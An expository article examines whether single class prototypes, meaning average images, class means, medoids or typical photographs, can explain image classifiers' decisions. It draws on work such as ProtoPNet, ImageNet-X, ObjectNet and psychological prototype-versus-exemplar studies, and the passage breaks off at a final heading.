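# Whether class prototypes exist for case-based explanations of natural image classifiers

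## What is a class prototype, and what must it do to explain a classification?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "3" or "dog". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled pictures and output a label without a reason. To supply a reason, some researchers build classifiers that display the label alongside a class prototype, which is a single image or vector of numbers that represents the whole class.

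Suppose a case-based classifier receives a handwritten 3. It outputs "3" and displays a stored 3. The explanation is that the two figures look alike, which anyone can check by eye. Suppose it then receives a photograph of a spaniel asleep on a sofa, outputs "dog", and displays a stored photograph of a greyhound running along a beach. The label is right, but the colour, posture, outline and background all differ. A viewer who finds this explanation convincing is probably relying on their own knowledge that both animals are dogs.

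The first explanation works because handwritten 3s have a common look that one picture can show. Photographs of dogs probably do not, though that depends a good deal on what "prototype" means.

### Cases, prototypes and parts

Justifying a new answer by pointing to a past example is a form of case-based reasoning, which Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe in *Interpretable Machine Learning* as solving a new problem with known solutions to similar past ones. They divide the techniques into two types. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps every training image, finds the few closest to the new one, and assigns their most common label. It can explain its answer by showing an instance, which is a single stored training image (psychologists call it an exemplar). A prototype classifier keeps a small set of representative cases and compares new images only with those, which saves computation.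 Another reason to prefer it, according to Rudin and colleagues, is that an image's nearest neighbour may be atypical of its class and so a poor basis for reasoning.

A part prototype differs from a class prototype in that it represents only a piece of an object, such as a beak or a wheel. It is a learned vector, shown as an image patch, and networks like ProtoPNet combine several of them to reach a label. The literature uses the term loosely. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, note that authors use "prototype" interchangeably for a full image and for a part of one. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, separate the two in a footnote but say in the same footnote that they will write "prototypes" for short. The distinction matters here because the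 success of prototypes for parts such as beaks is not evidence that a single image can represent a species.

### The nearest-prototype rule

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly. If a dog moves slightly to the left in the frame, a large share of the pixels change and the dog does not. A neural network therefore first turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $f(x)$, a list of numbers that training has shaped so that images with the same label tend to receive similar lists. The space of these vectors is the feature space. If each class $c$ has one prototype $p_c$ in that space, and $d$ measures distance, the basic rule is to pick the class with the nearest prototype:

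$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\min_c \; d\big(f(x),\, p_c\big)$$

The usual choice for $p_c$ is the mean of the feature vectors of the class's $n_c$ training images, also known as the class centre:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \,\in\, c} f(x_i)$$

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, use this rule to recognise new classes from a handful of examples. They explicitly assume that there is a feature space where the images of each class cluster around a single point. They justify using the mean by noting that no other point has a smaller total squared distance to the class members, but this is true of any set of points, however scattered, so it isn't evidence of a cluster. They also prove that, with squared distance, the rule is equivalent to an ordinary linear classifier with weights $2\mu_c$ and bias $-\mu_c^\top\mu_c$. A class centre can therefore function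 purely as a row of weights, without corresponding to any image, so the word "prototype" ought to be used with caution.

The main alternative to the mean is the medoid, the member of the class with the smallest total distance to the other members:

$$m_c = \arg\min_{j \,\in\, c} \sum_{i \,\in\, c} d\big(f(x_i), f(x_j)\big)$$

Strictly, the prototype is the vector $f(x_{m_c})$, and the classifier shows the image $x_{m_c}$. Medoids are appealing because they are always real images. *Tree Space Prototypes* (2016) restricts its prototypes to training examples on the grounds that linear combinations of images, such as means, are not meaningful. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) treats cluster medoids as prototypes for the same kind of use.

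A class mean can classify perfectly even when nothing in the class resembles it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose feature space is a line, and five dog photographs sit at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, the first three taken on lawns and the last two on sofas. Their mean is 4.4, in a gap where there are no dogs. Their medoid is the lawn photograph at 2, which represents the sofa photographs poorly. If the cat photographs lie around a mean of 30, the nearest-prototype rule with means still labels every dog correctly, since even the dog at 10 is only 5.6 from the dog mean and 20 from the cat mean. High accuracy therefore shows that the classes are well separated, but not that each class has images near its centre.

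Groups like the lawn and sofa pictures are subclasses, which are groups within a class that the labels do not mark. They also cause problems in real systems. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) averages 16 images per class so that one odd image has little effect on the mean, but it acknowledges that a single mean under-represents classes with several visual subgroups. It proposes using several means per class.

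### A network that shows its prototypes

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the first deep network to classify by prototypes, according to Rudin and colleagues. The network contains an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a 784-pixel image of a digit into 40 numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The encoded image also goes to a prototype layer, which stores 15 prototypes, each a vector of 40 numbers, and computes the squared distance from the encoded image to each prototype. A last layer multiplies these distances by learned weights to score the ten digits. Because a prototype has the same form as an encoded image, the decoder can turn it into a picture.

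With one prototype per class and fixed weights, this network would follow the nearest-prototype rule exactly. Li and colleagues mention this special case but do not pursue it, because one does not usually know how many prototypes a class needs.

Training minimises a sum of four terms,

$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2 .$$

$E$ penalises wrong labels and $R$ penalises bad reconstructions by the autoencoder. The other two tie the $m$ prototypes to the $n$ training images:

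$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i \|p_j - f(x_i)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j \|f(x_i) - p_j\|^2 .$$

$R_1$ pulls every prototype towards some training image, so that it decodes to something realistic. $R_2$ pulls every training image towards some prototype, so that the prototypes cover all the data. Li and colleagues tested both terms on computer renderings of cars, where the class is the viewing angle. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real images, and without $R_2$, some prototypes were nearly alike and parts of the data had no representative. Neither term uses class labels, so neither requires a single prototype to cover a class.

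The network's results on handwritten digits are about as good as explanation by prototype gets. It reached 99.22% test accuracy, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar size. The decoded prototypes are sharp and mostly look like digits a person might have written. For one test image of a 6, the three nearest prototypes were the three that look like 6s, at distances of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41, and the network gave the label 6 a probability of 99.99%.

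Even here, classes and prototypes do not quite match one to one. Going by the learned weights, seven of the ten digits have a single prototype that looks like them. The 3 has two, with different curves, and the 6 has three, with different loops. The 2 also has three, one of which the network shares with 7 and 8. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, had found the same on digits from US postal codes. Their method picks as few real images as possible to serve as prototypes, such that most members of a class have a prototype of their own class nearby and few have one of another class. It picked many more 0s than 1s from roughly equal numbers of each, because people write 0 in more ways.

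Bien and Tibshirani give each class a set of prototypes and assign a new image to the class of the nearest one. This is the basic rule above if each set has one member, and the nearest-neighbour classifier if each set holds all the training images of its class. Class prototypes and instances are therefore two ends of one scale. How many prototypes a class needs depends on its within-class variation, the differences among images that share a label. If handwritten 6s need three prototypes, dogs probably need more.

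Rudin and Chen, who both worked on the digit network, later seem to have reached a similar conclusion. In their 2021 survey, they write that comparing whole images with whole images "makes little sense", since an image may resemble one past image in some respects and a different one in others.

### Four ways for a prototype to exist

People who say that a class has a prototype may mean any of the following:

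- an average image, the pixel-by-pixel mean of the class's pictures;
- a class centre, the mean of its feature vectors;
- a typical image, a real picture that people or models treat as a good example of the class;
- an image that visibly resembles most members of the class.

*Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) describes the prototype of psychological theory as "something like the average or most typical example", but the average and the most typical example are different things that are easy to confuse.

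Every class, however mixed, has an average image and a class centre because we can always calculate an average, so the only question is whether they are useful. If half the dogs in a class face left and half face right, the average image has a faint head at each end and resembles no dog. The class centre can fall in a gap between examples, as at 4.4 above, and still separate dogs from cats.

An image can be typical of its class without resembling most of the class. Everyone might agree that a Labrador in profile is a good example of a dog, but it would look very little like a pug seen from the front. The network also might not place the Labrador near the class centre, since people and networks may judge by different features.

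A prototype can also resemble images without being a typical image itself. In the car experiment of Li and colleagues, the decoded prototypes all had the same "average" colour, because colour does not help to tell viewing angles apart. Each prototype looks like the cars at its angle but is not a picture of any of them. Resemblance that a person can see also does not ensure closeness in feature space. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues rotated a photograph of a western grebe by 25 degrees, one of the part prototypes that ProtoPNet then ranked closest was a patch of background from a photograph of another species. A person would have seen the same bird, tilted, though this example covers only one image and one network.

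### What an explanation needs

A class prototype can explain a classification only if the classifier uses it to reach the decision, a person can see it, and it both resembles the classified image and represents the class.

*ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) includes the first two requirements in its definition of a transparent model. A picture that someone selects after the network has decided only illustrates the decision, and a different picture could have been selected without changing the label. A prototype that is a mean is hard to show because it is only a vector. One can decode it, as Li and colleagues do. One can also show the nearest training image, but the network doesn't compute with that image, so Gautam and colleagues count this as only an approximation to transparency. A third option, called projection, is to replace the vector with the feature vector of the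 nearest training image or patch. The network then computes with the features of the image or patch that the viewer sees, though moving the vector may reduce accuracy.

The third requirement is that a person can see the likeness between a prototype and the region that the network matched to it. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) point out in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* that a person may understand a prototype and still see no such likeness. Their point about parts also applies to whole images. None of the four loss terms of Li and colleagues measures whether people see the likeness. $R_1$ and $R_2$ reward closeness in feature space, which for digits happens to agree fairly well with what people see.

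Bien and Tibshirani give a workable version of the fourth requirement: a representative lies close to many members of its own class and far from members of other classes. This requirement conflicts with resemblance to the image being classified when the class is varied. The best match for the sleeping spaniel is another sleeping spaniel, which represents dogs badly. A picture that represents dogs better will usually look less like the sleeping spaniel. A single image of the digit 1 can satisfy both requirements, and the case for class prototypes in photographs depends on how often a single photograph can do the same.

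### The standard datasets

Most of the evidence comes from six image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, each centred on a plain background. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels on a side, in ten broad classes such as airplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes. CUB-200-2011 contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars contains roughly 16,000 photographs of 196 car models. ImageNet is far larger and more varied. Most researchers use a version with 1,000 classes and over a million training images, but some use much smaller subsets. Davoodi and colleagues, for example, kept seven classes, including foxes, wolves and domestic cats.

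## How much do photographs of one class differ from each other?

The average image is the easiest of the four candidates to check, because it requires neither a neural network nor a judgment about what is typical. The average of MNIST's handwritten 3s is a soft-edged but legible 3, whereas the average of a few hundred ordinary photographs of dogs is a grey blur.

### Why photographs average to grey

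Imagine photographs one pixel high and six pixels wide, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Each shows the same black dog, two pixels wide, on snow. The dog stands at the left edge in half of the photographs and at the right edge in the rest.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on the left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog on the right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
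| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average shows a grey dog at each end, although no photograph in the class has a grey dog or two dogs. If the dog stands in the middle in some photographs, and all three positions are equally common, every pixel of the average is 2/3 and the dog is no longer visible. The dog is the same in every photograph, so only its changing position causes the blur.

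Lining the dogs up doesn't necessarily make a dog visible in the average photograph. If the dog always stands on the left, but half of the photographs show a black dog on snow and half show a white dog on black asphalt, every pixel of the average is 0.5, a uniform grey.

Both effects follow from one formula. Let $q_j$ be the share of a class's pictures in which the object covers pixel $j$, let $a$ be the mean brightness of the object, and let $b$ be the mean brightness of the background. If brightness does not depend on position, pixel $j$ of the average image is

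$$\bar{x}_j = q_j a + (1-q_j)\,b = b + q_j(a-b).$$

An outline is visible only if $q_j$ changes sharply from one pixel to the next and $a$ is far from $b$. MNIST digits meet both conditions because they are centred and their strokes always contrast with the background in the same way. In ordinary photographs, $q_j$ changes gradually across the frame, and objects are sometimes lighter and sometimes darker than the background.

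A grey average therefore doesn't prove that the objects in a class look different. Stop signs look much the same everywhere, but a thousand photographs with the sign in different parts of the frame would still average to grey. To produce a recognisable average, the photographs have to line up, which is a stricter condition than the objects looking alike. When psychologists matched the outlines of objects for size and orientation before averaging them, people could recognise the resulting shapes.

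### Average images as a check on datasets

Computer vision researchers have mostly used average images to check their datasets, and they regard a recognisable average as a bad sign. One early dataset they checked was Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 object categories that was the standard recognition test in the mid-2000s. *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (Ponce, Berg and colleagues, 2006) shows average images for 100 of the dataset's classes. Antonio Torralba, a co-author, made them by resizing every photograph to 150 by 128 pixels, averaging the colours and stretching the contrast.

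Many of the classes are easy to recognise from the average alone. The averages would have been almost uniform if the objects had varied widely in pose and position. Ponce and colleagues conclude that most of the photographs have little clutter and show a centred object in a stereotypical pose, so an algorithm could score well without handling other kinds of photograph. Even a crude baseline that resized whole grey images to one size and compared them by correlation classified 16% correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing.

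The 2006 edition of PASCAL, a recognition contest with ten classes such as bus, cat and sheep, provides a contrast. Its average images are far more uniform, and the categories are barely visible in them. The comparison is slightly unfair to PASCAL because its 5,304 photographs contain 9,507 labelled objects, and each average covers every photograph that contains the category. A picture of a person with a horse therefore counts towards both averages, and some of the blur must come from these extra objects. Still, researchers criticised the Caltech-101 photographs, whose averages are readable, as unrealistic. Torralba and Efros (2011) later named Caltech-101, but also PASCAL, among the datasets that had become "closed worlds unto themselves".

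Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) quantified the same idea in *ImageNet*, the paper that introduced the dataset. A flat picture compresses to a smaller file than a detailed one, so the average image of a more diverse class should take up less space. For four randomly chosen animals (elephant, okapi, panda and platypus), they averaged photographs from ImageNet and Caltech-101 separately, using equal numbers from each. They then shrank each average to 32 by 32 pixels and saved it as a lossless JPG. The ImageNet averages were blurrier and had smaller files. A similar comparison found about the same diversity in ImageNet and Caltech-256, which was designed to be more varied than Caltech-101.

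This is decent evidence for a ranking of datasets but little else. It covers four animals, and the chart spans only about 900 to 1,100 bytes, some of which every JPG file needs whatever it shows. It is also impossible to tell from file size whether photographs differ because the elephant moved or because the background changed. And some of ImageNet's diversity is deliberate, because Deng and colleagues told the people who checked the photographs to accept them regardless of clutter, hidden parts or the number of objects.

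### What varies within an ImageNet class

For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), trained annotators examined all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, and 12,000 random training images. They saw each image next to three "class-prototypical" images of the same class, because it is hard to say how a single picture varies without a comparison. They ticked which of sixteen factors set the image apart from the three, and added a short description and a one-word summary. The example form shows a cow standing in water at a beach, with ticks for pose, background, colour and several other factors.

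An annotator could tick any number of factors. To find the main difference, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used a language model to pick the ticked factor closest in meaning to the annotator's description. The table gives the leading factors, with percentages calculated from their counts.

| Factor | Ticked, validation images | Main difference, validation images | Ticked, training images |
|---|---|---|---|
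| Pose or position in the frame | 80% | 30% | 86% |
| Background | 71% | 29% | 80% |
| Pattern | 31% | 12% | 57% |
| Colour | 26% | 12% | 31% |
| Subcategory, such as breed | 7% | 1% | 6% |
| Object smaller in the frame | 6% | 3% | 10% |
| Shape | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Several objects | 4% | under 1% | 4% |
| Partial view | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Texture | 2% | 1% | 2% |

The shares for pose and background add up to 151%, so at least half of the validation images differ from the prototypes in both, which is a lot of variation for a class prototype to cover. Some of this variation is probably slight, because an annotator could tick "pose" for a small turn of the head or an object a little off-centre. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues introduced the "main difference" measure partly to stop such small changes from dominating. Even by that measure, pose or background is the main difference for about 60% of the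 images.

The figure for subcategory is low because ImageNet's classes are narrow. Many are single dog breeds, which leaves little room for variation in breed. A class called "dog", as in CIFAR-10, would have far more variation of this kind. The mix of factors also depends on what the class contains. Photographs of dogs vary more than average in pose and background but less in colour and pattern, whereas clothing and household goods vary more in colour and pattern and less in pose.

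The percentages are rough, since only one person annotated each image. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues describe the training and validation images as having similar distributions of factors, which is true for most of the table. But annotators ticked "pattern" for 57% of the training images and only 31% of the validation images. The annotators probably applied different standards, since the photographs themselves seem unlikely to differ that much.

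### Common differences cause few errors

One might expect the most common differences to cause the most mistakes. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested this on about 2,200 models, using the main difference of each image and the ratio

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1 - \text{accuracy on all images}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the factor makes no difference. The highest ratios were for texture, subcategory and occlusion (another object or a person hiding part of the object), all of which are rare. A vision transformer (a common type of network) with 84% overall accuracy had ratios a little above 2 for these factors, so it mislabelled about a third of such images, compared with 16% of all images. Most models had a lower error rate than average on images that differed mainly in pose or background.

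The high ratios come from small groups of images. Texture is the main difference in 283 images and occlusion in 140, and testing thousands of models on them does not enlarge the sample. Some answers counted as mistakes may also be correct, because ImageNet's labels are less reliable on these kinds of image.

The result for pose and background matters more here, and it is based on nearly 30,000 images. These differences are very common in training images, and networks apparently learn to disregard them. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues retrained a network with more aggressive random cropping, differences in pose became less common among its errors. A network can therefore label a photograph correctly even when its pose and background are nothing like the prototype's. This is good for accuracy, but it leaves fewer visible similarities for explaining the label by resemblance to the prototype.

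### Typical for whom?

The prototypes in ImageNet-X are the images that a ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, classified correctly with the highest confidence. People did not choose them. They are typical only as measured by one model's confidence, which can be high for reasons that have little to do with being a good example of the class, such as a plain background or a view that is frequent in the training data.

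Youbi Idrissi and colleagues defend the choice by testing the prototypes on 115 models that are more accurate than the ResNet-50. The models' average accuracy was 99.4%. With three prototypes for each of 1,000 classes, that is about 18 mistakes per model in 3,000 images. They infer from this that all good models seem to agree on the set of prototypes.

This inference is too strong. The check shows that these images are easy for good models, but many thousands of other images are probably just as easy. The other models would agree on the prototypes if they ranked the images by their own confidence and put roughly the same three at the top of each class. Accuracy does not measure this. The 115 models also learned from much the same photographs and labels, so their results are not independent. The 99.4% does rule out that the prototypes are quirks of one network. They are clear examples of their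 classes, which is necessary but not sufficient for an image to be typical.

### Photographs without the usual view

Both file sizes and annotations measure variation among photographs that people chose to take and put online. People tend to photograph chairs upright, from the front, in rooms where chairs belong. To avoid this habit, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built the test set *ObjectNet* by paying nearly 6,000 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to photograph household objects at home. For each photograph, they randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of 50 rotations and one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). The instructions almost always described the object only in words, so that workers would not look for a particular kind of chair.

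Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs. These cover 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. The researchers did not make the photographs hard in other ways, and the objects are mostly centred and seldom hidden. In a preliminary test with seven people, accuracy was around 95%.

Six networks trained on ImageNet, published between 2012 and 2018, were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet's photographs than on ImageNet's, for the classes the two datasets share. One of them, ResNet-152, labelled 29% of the ObjectNet photographs in these classes correctly. Retraining its last layer on 16 ObjectNet images per class raised this to 45%, and using 64 images per class raised it to 50%. This retraining included unusual views of the same kinds of object, so unfamiliarity with the new photographs does not explain the whole drop.

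Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the three things they varied. Between the best and the worst setting, accuracy differed by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. These figures are probably too high, because they come from ranking the settings from best to worst within each class and then averaging across classes, which produces a gap even if the setting has no effect. Each class has about 160 photographs, or around 40 per room, so chance could account for a good part of a 15-point difference. The overall drop does not have this problem, although it may also reflect dim rooms, phone cameras and unusual specimens.

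The drop also no longer reflects what models can do. *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports recent scores for image encoders trained on very large collections of captioned pictures. These encoders classify each photograph by matching it to written class names, without labelled examples from the test datasets.

| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PE-core G | 85.4% | 88.2% |
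| SigLIP2-g-opt | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| MoE-ViE-H | 85.1% | 87.0% |

The gap has closed, and all three encoders now score slightly higher on ObjectNet. The two columns cover different sets of classes, and the encoders had far more training data than the networks of 2019, so the table does not show what caused the improvement. Encoder size seems to have helped. Zhang and colleagues separately compared ordinary encoders with the same amount of training, and a small one scored 17 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while a larger one scored only 5 points lower.

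Better models don't make the photographs look more alike. A teapot lying on its side in a bathroom still looks very little like a teapot in a catalogue, even if an encoder now represents both in a way that matches the same class name. Better models arguably make it harder to explain decisions with class prototypes, because there are more correct decisions about odd-looking photographs to explain.

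### The average image and the typical image

The average image of a class fails as a prototype for ordinary photographs. It can be recognizable when the pictures are aligned, as in MNIST and Caltech-101, and cropping photographs of birds or cars to the object aligns them somewhat better. But in these cases, a recognizable average depends as much on how someone prepared the pictures as on the class.

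The case for typical images is stronger. ImageNet's classes contain pictures that nearly every good model recognises, and an upright chair seen from the front is surely a better example of a chair than one photographed from below. But how typical a view is depends partly on the habits of photographers. ImageNet consists largely of ordinary views, as Barbu and colleagues complain, yet most of its images differ from their prototypes in pose, background or both. Even fewer images would match their prototypes in ObjectNet, where objects are randomly rotated.

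A viewer comparing a typical image with a new photograph of the same class should therefore expect a different pose and background. The object may still look similar, particularly in a narrow class such as a dog breed, and a network may place the two pictures close together in feature space. ImageNet-X does not show whether people would pick the same typical images as a ResNet-50, because the network had already selected the ones its annotators saw.

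## Do people sort photographs by one prototype per category?

Psychologists have argued since the late 1960s about how people know that an unfamiliar animal is a dog. On one view, a person builds a prototype, a summary of the category, and compares new things with it. On the rival view, a person remembers individual dogs and compares new things with those. Flannagan (1986) lists a third possibility, that people keep track of how often each feature occurs in a category. If people sort photographs by one prototype per category, a class prototype might be a natural explanation even for a class as mixed as dogs.

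### Dot patterns and family resemblance

The early evidence came from experiments with dot patterns. Michael Posner and his colleagues placed nine dots on a grid, treated the pattern as a prototype, and made distorted copies by moving each dot a little at random. According to the abstract of Posner and Keele's 1968 paper, reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, people can learn to sort such copies into groups without ever seeing the prototypes. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) cites the 1968 paper for the finding that people favour the unseen prototype in recognition tests.

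These categories had prototypes because the experimenters built each one around a single pattern, whereas nobody designed natural categories such as dogs that way. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch argued that natural categories have no defining features but do have better and worse examples. A pigeon, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. In 1975, Rosch and Mervis explained typicality by family resemblance, meaning that the most typical members share the most attributes with the rest of the category and the fewest with other categories.

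*Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (Pino, Nascimento and Campos, 2021) illustrates family resemblance with four items whose features are AB, BC, CD and DE. No feature is common to all four. BC and CD are the most typical because each shares a feature with two other items, while AB and DE each share a feature with only one. But BC has nothing in common with DE, and there is no reason to choose BC over CD as the prototype. The paper reports that such ties led theorists to stop identifying the prototype with a particular member and to treat it as an abstraction. So people can agree on which members are typical even when no member resembles all the others.

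### Average outlines

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Rosch, Mervis and colleagues came closer to asking whether a category has a visible prototype. They asked how general a category can be before its members stop looking alike. "Chair" is narrower than "furniture" and broader than "kitchen chair", and they call this middle level basic.

The researchers chose 16 basic categories, four each from clothing, vehicles, animals and furniture, and collected at least 100 pictures for each. They discarded pictures that showed the object from an unusual side or with something in front of it, and picked four at random from the rest. Then they scaled and rotated the objects to match and traced their outlines. To average two outlines, they drew a new line halfway between them.

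Twenty students saw averages of two objects from the same basic category, such as two chairs. They named the object correctly for 25 of 32 averages (78%). Another twenty students saw averages that mixed basic categories, such as a chair and a table. They chose the right broad category from eight options for 11 of 32 averages, compared with the 4 expected from guessing. Some of these answers were correct because one of the two objects was still recognisable. When Rosch and colleagues set those cases aside, the students did no better than chance. Averages within a narrower category, such as two kitchen chairs, were no easier to name than averages of two different kinds of chair.

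People therefore seem able to recognise an average shape for chairs but not for furniture. This is encouraging for class prototypes, since most CIFAR-10 classes, such as cat and truck, are about as general as "chair".

However, the result depends heavily on how Rosch and colleagues prepared the pictures. They matched size and orientation, which removed the shifts that turn an average of photographs grey, and traced outlines, which removed colour, pattern and background. These steps largely removed differences in pose and background, the most common differences in ImageNet-X. Each average also combined only two objects, so a student could have named an average of two cats correctly by recognising one cat's outline. The experiment did not control for this as it did for mixed averages.

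When Rosch and colleagues asked 61 students how they imagined each object, over 90% pictured furniture from the front and vehicles from the side. People may well have a standard mental view of a chair, but many photographs of chairs don't match it.

### One centre or every stored instance

Medin and Schaffer (1978) showed that typicality effects do not require a prototype, and Nosofsky (1986) developed their idea into the standard exemplar model. On this account, people store the instances they have met and add up a new item's similarity to each one. An unseen dot prototype then feels familiar because it is fairly close to every distorted copy, so the sum is large. Similarly, a pigeon seems typical because it resembles many stored birds.

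Both theories fit the same mathematical frame. As before, $f(x)$ is a picture's feature vector and $\mu_c$ is the category mean. Similarity falls off exponentially with squared distance. A prototype model measures similarity to one centre,

$$S_{\text{proto}}(x,c) = \exp\!\big(-\|f(x)-\mu_c\|^2\big),$$

and an exemplar model sums it over all stored instances,

$$S_{\text{ex}}(x,c) = \sum_{i\,\in\,c}\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\|f(x)-f(x_i)\|^2\big).$$

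The number $\beta$ controls how quickly distant instances stop counting. When it is very large, only the nearest instance matters, as in a nearest-neighbour classifier. In either model, the probability that a person answers $c$ is

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{S(x,c)^{\gamma}}{\sum_k S(x,k)^{\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how consistently people choose the most similar category.

The models make different predictions when a category has separate clusters. The five dog photographs from the earlier example are at 0, 1 and 2 (on lawns) and at 9 and 10 (on sofas), with a mean of 4.4. This time, five cat photographs are at 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, with a mean of 13. A new photograph of a dog on a sofa is at 9.5. With $\beta=\gamma=1$, the results are as follows.

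| | Similarity to dogs | Similarity to cats | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype model | $e^{-26.01}$ | $e^{-12.25}$ | Cat (over 99.9%) |
| Exemplar model | 1.56 | 0.11 | Dog (94%) |

The prototype model fails because the new photograph is 5.1 from the dog mean and 3.5 from the cat mean. In the exemplar model, the two sofa dogs, each 0.5 away, outweigh all the other examples.

Experimenters designed many laboratory categories to distinguish the models in this way. In these experiments, people with enough training could learn complicated boundaries that a prototype model cannot produce, and most of the studies supported exemplar models. But nearly all the studies used simple artificial stimuli that differed in a few obvious ways, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for photographs.

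### Half a million judgments

To find out, Battleday and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10H dataset. They enlarged the 10,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's test set from 32 to 160 pixels on a side, and 2,570 Mechanical Turk workers sorted them into the ten classes. Each person labelled 200 photographs as quickly and accurately as possible, which produced 511,400 judgments, or about 51 per photograph. People chose the official label 95% of the time on average. They were unanimous on about a third of the photographs, and they most often confused cats with dogs, deer with horses, and cars with trucks.

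Disagreements between people are the useful data for testing a model of how they sort photographs. If 60% of people call the animal in a blurry photograph a dog and 40% call it a cat, a good model should predict that split, not just the more common label.

Both models need feature vectors as input, so neither can run directly on a photograph. Battleday and colleagues tried five kinds: raw pixels, a hand-designed description of edges, features from a network that learned without labels, and features from two networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 (AlexNet and the more accurate DenseNet). The choice of features mattered much more than whether the model used prototypes or exemplars. Both models predicted how people sorted the photographs well from the two classifiers' features and poorly from the other three kinds.

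Prototype and exemplar models did about equally well when they used the same features. This is surprising because a prototype model compares each photograph with only ten centres, while the exemplar model compares it with 10,000 stored photographs. The best prototype model beat the exemplar model by 2% on one measure, how often a model predicted people's second most common answer.

The successful prototype models kept the category means but also learned from human answers how much each feature should count. The "linear" version learned one set of weights for all categories, and the "quadratic" version learned a separate set for each. The classic model, which measures only distance to the mean, predicted people's answers least well of the prototype models, and less well than the probabilities that the trained networks assigned to the ten labels. It is also the version closest to a class centre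 that a classifier could display.

### From "outperform" to "comparably"

The published article makes a weaker claim than the preprint, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), although both use the same judgments.

| | 2019 preprint | 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 511,400 | 511,400 |
| Participants | 2,571 | 2,570 |
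| Kinds of features | 4 | 5 (adds raw pixels) |
| Claim in the abstract | Prototype models "outperform" exemplar models | Prototype models "perform comparably" |
| Exemplar model against the trained network's own probabilities | About equal | Better |
| Simulations with artificial categories | None | Yes |

Even in the preprint, the results section makes a weaker claim than the abstract. It reports that the two kinds of model perform about equally well on average, though a prototype model is best for each set of features. One of the preprint's leading prototype models learned the boundaries between categories directly from human answers, and the article omits this model.

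An earlier study, *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017), used 302,778 judgments in which people labelled about 2,000 photographs as birds or planes. An exemplar model predicted these judgments best, with several prototype models close behind. Which theory predicts better changes from study to study, so the two seem to perform comparably.

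### Why a single centre is enough

The article's simulations help to explain the tie. Battleday and colleagues generated artificial categories with varying numbers of features. The most complex categories each combined two separate clusters. When there were plenty of examples, the exemplar model was more accurate with few features, as in most laboratory studies, but the two models were equally accurate with many features.

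If each category has one centre and all categories share the same weights, the boundary between two categories is flat. On a line or a plane, a flat boundary often cannot separate two categories that each have two clusters. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the boundary can face many more directions, and one of them will often separate the categories. A model with one centre per category can then sort photographs well, even if a centre falls in a gap between clusters.

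Training a network on labels makes the task easier still. Suppose training replaces the line in the example above with one on which all dogs, whether on lawns or on sofas, lie between 0 and 1, and all cats lie between 9 and 10. Both models now label the sofa dog correctly, and a single dog centre at 0.5 is enough. The features now place different-looking dogs close together, but a picture of a class prototype would still have to show how the dogs vary.

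Battleday and colleagues acknowledge that AlexNet and DenseNet learned features that suit flat boundaries between categories, which favours prototypes. But they note that prototypes also tied with exemplars on raw pixels and hand-designed features, which were not trained to suit such boundaries. That is a fair point about geometry, but a tie between two models that both predict people's judgements poorly is weak evidence about how people sort photographs.

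The task also measured only labels. No participant judged whether a photograph looked like a prototype or chose a picture to represent a category. A class centre can therefore predict how people sort photographs without supplying a picture that represents the category.

### How exemplar theorists might reply

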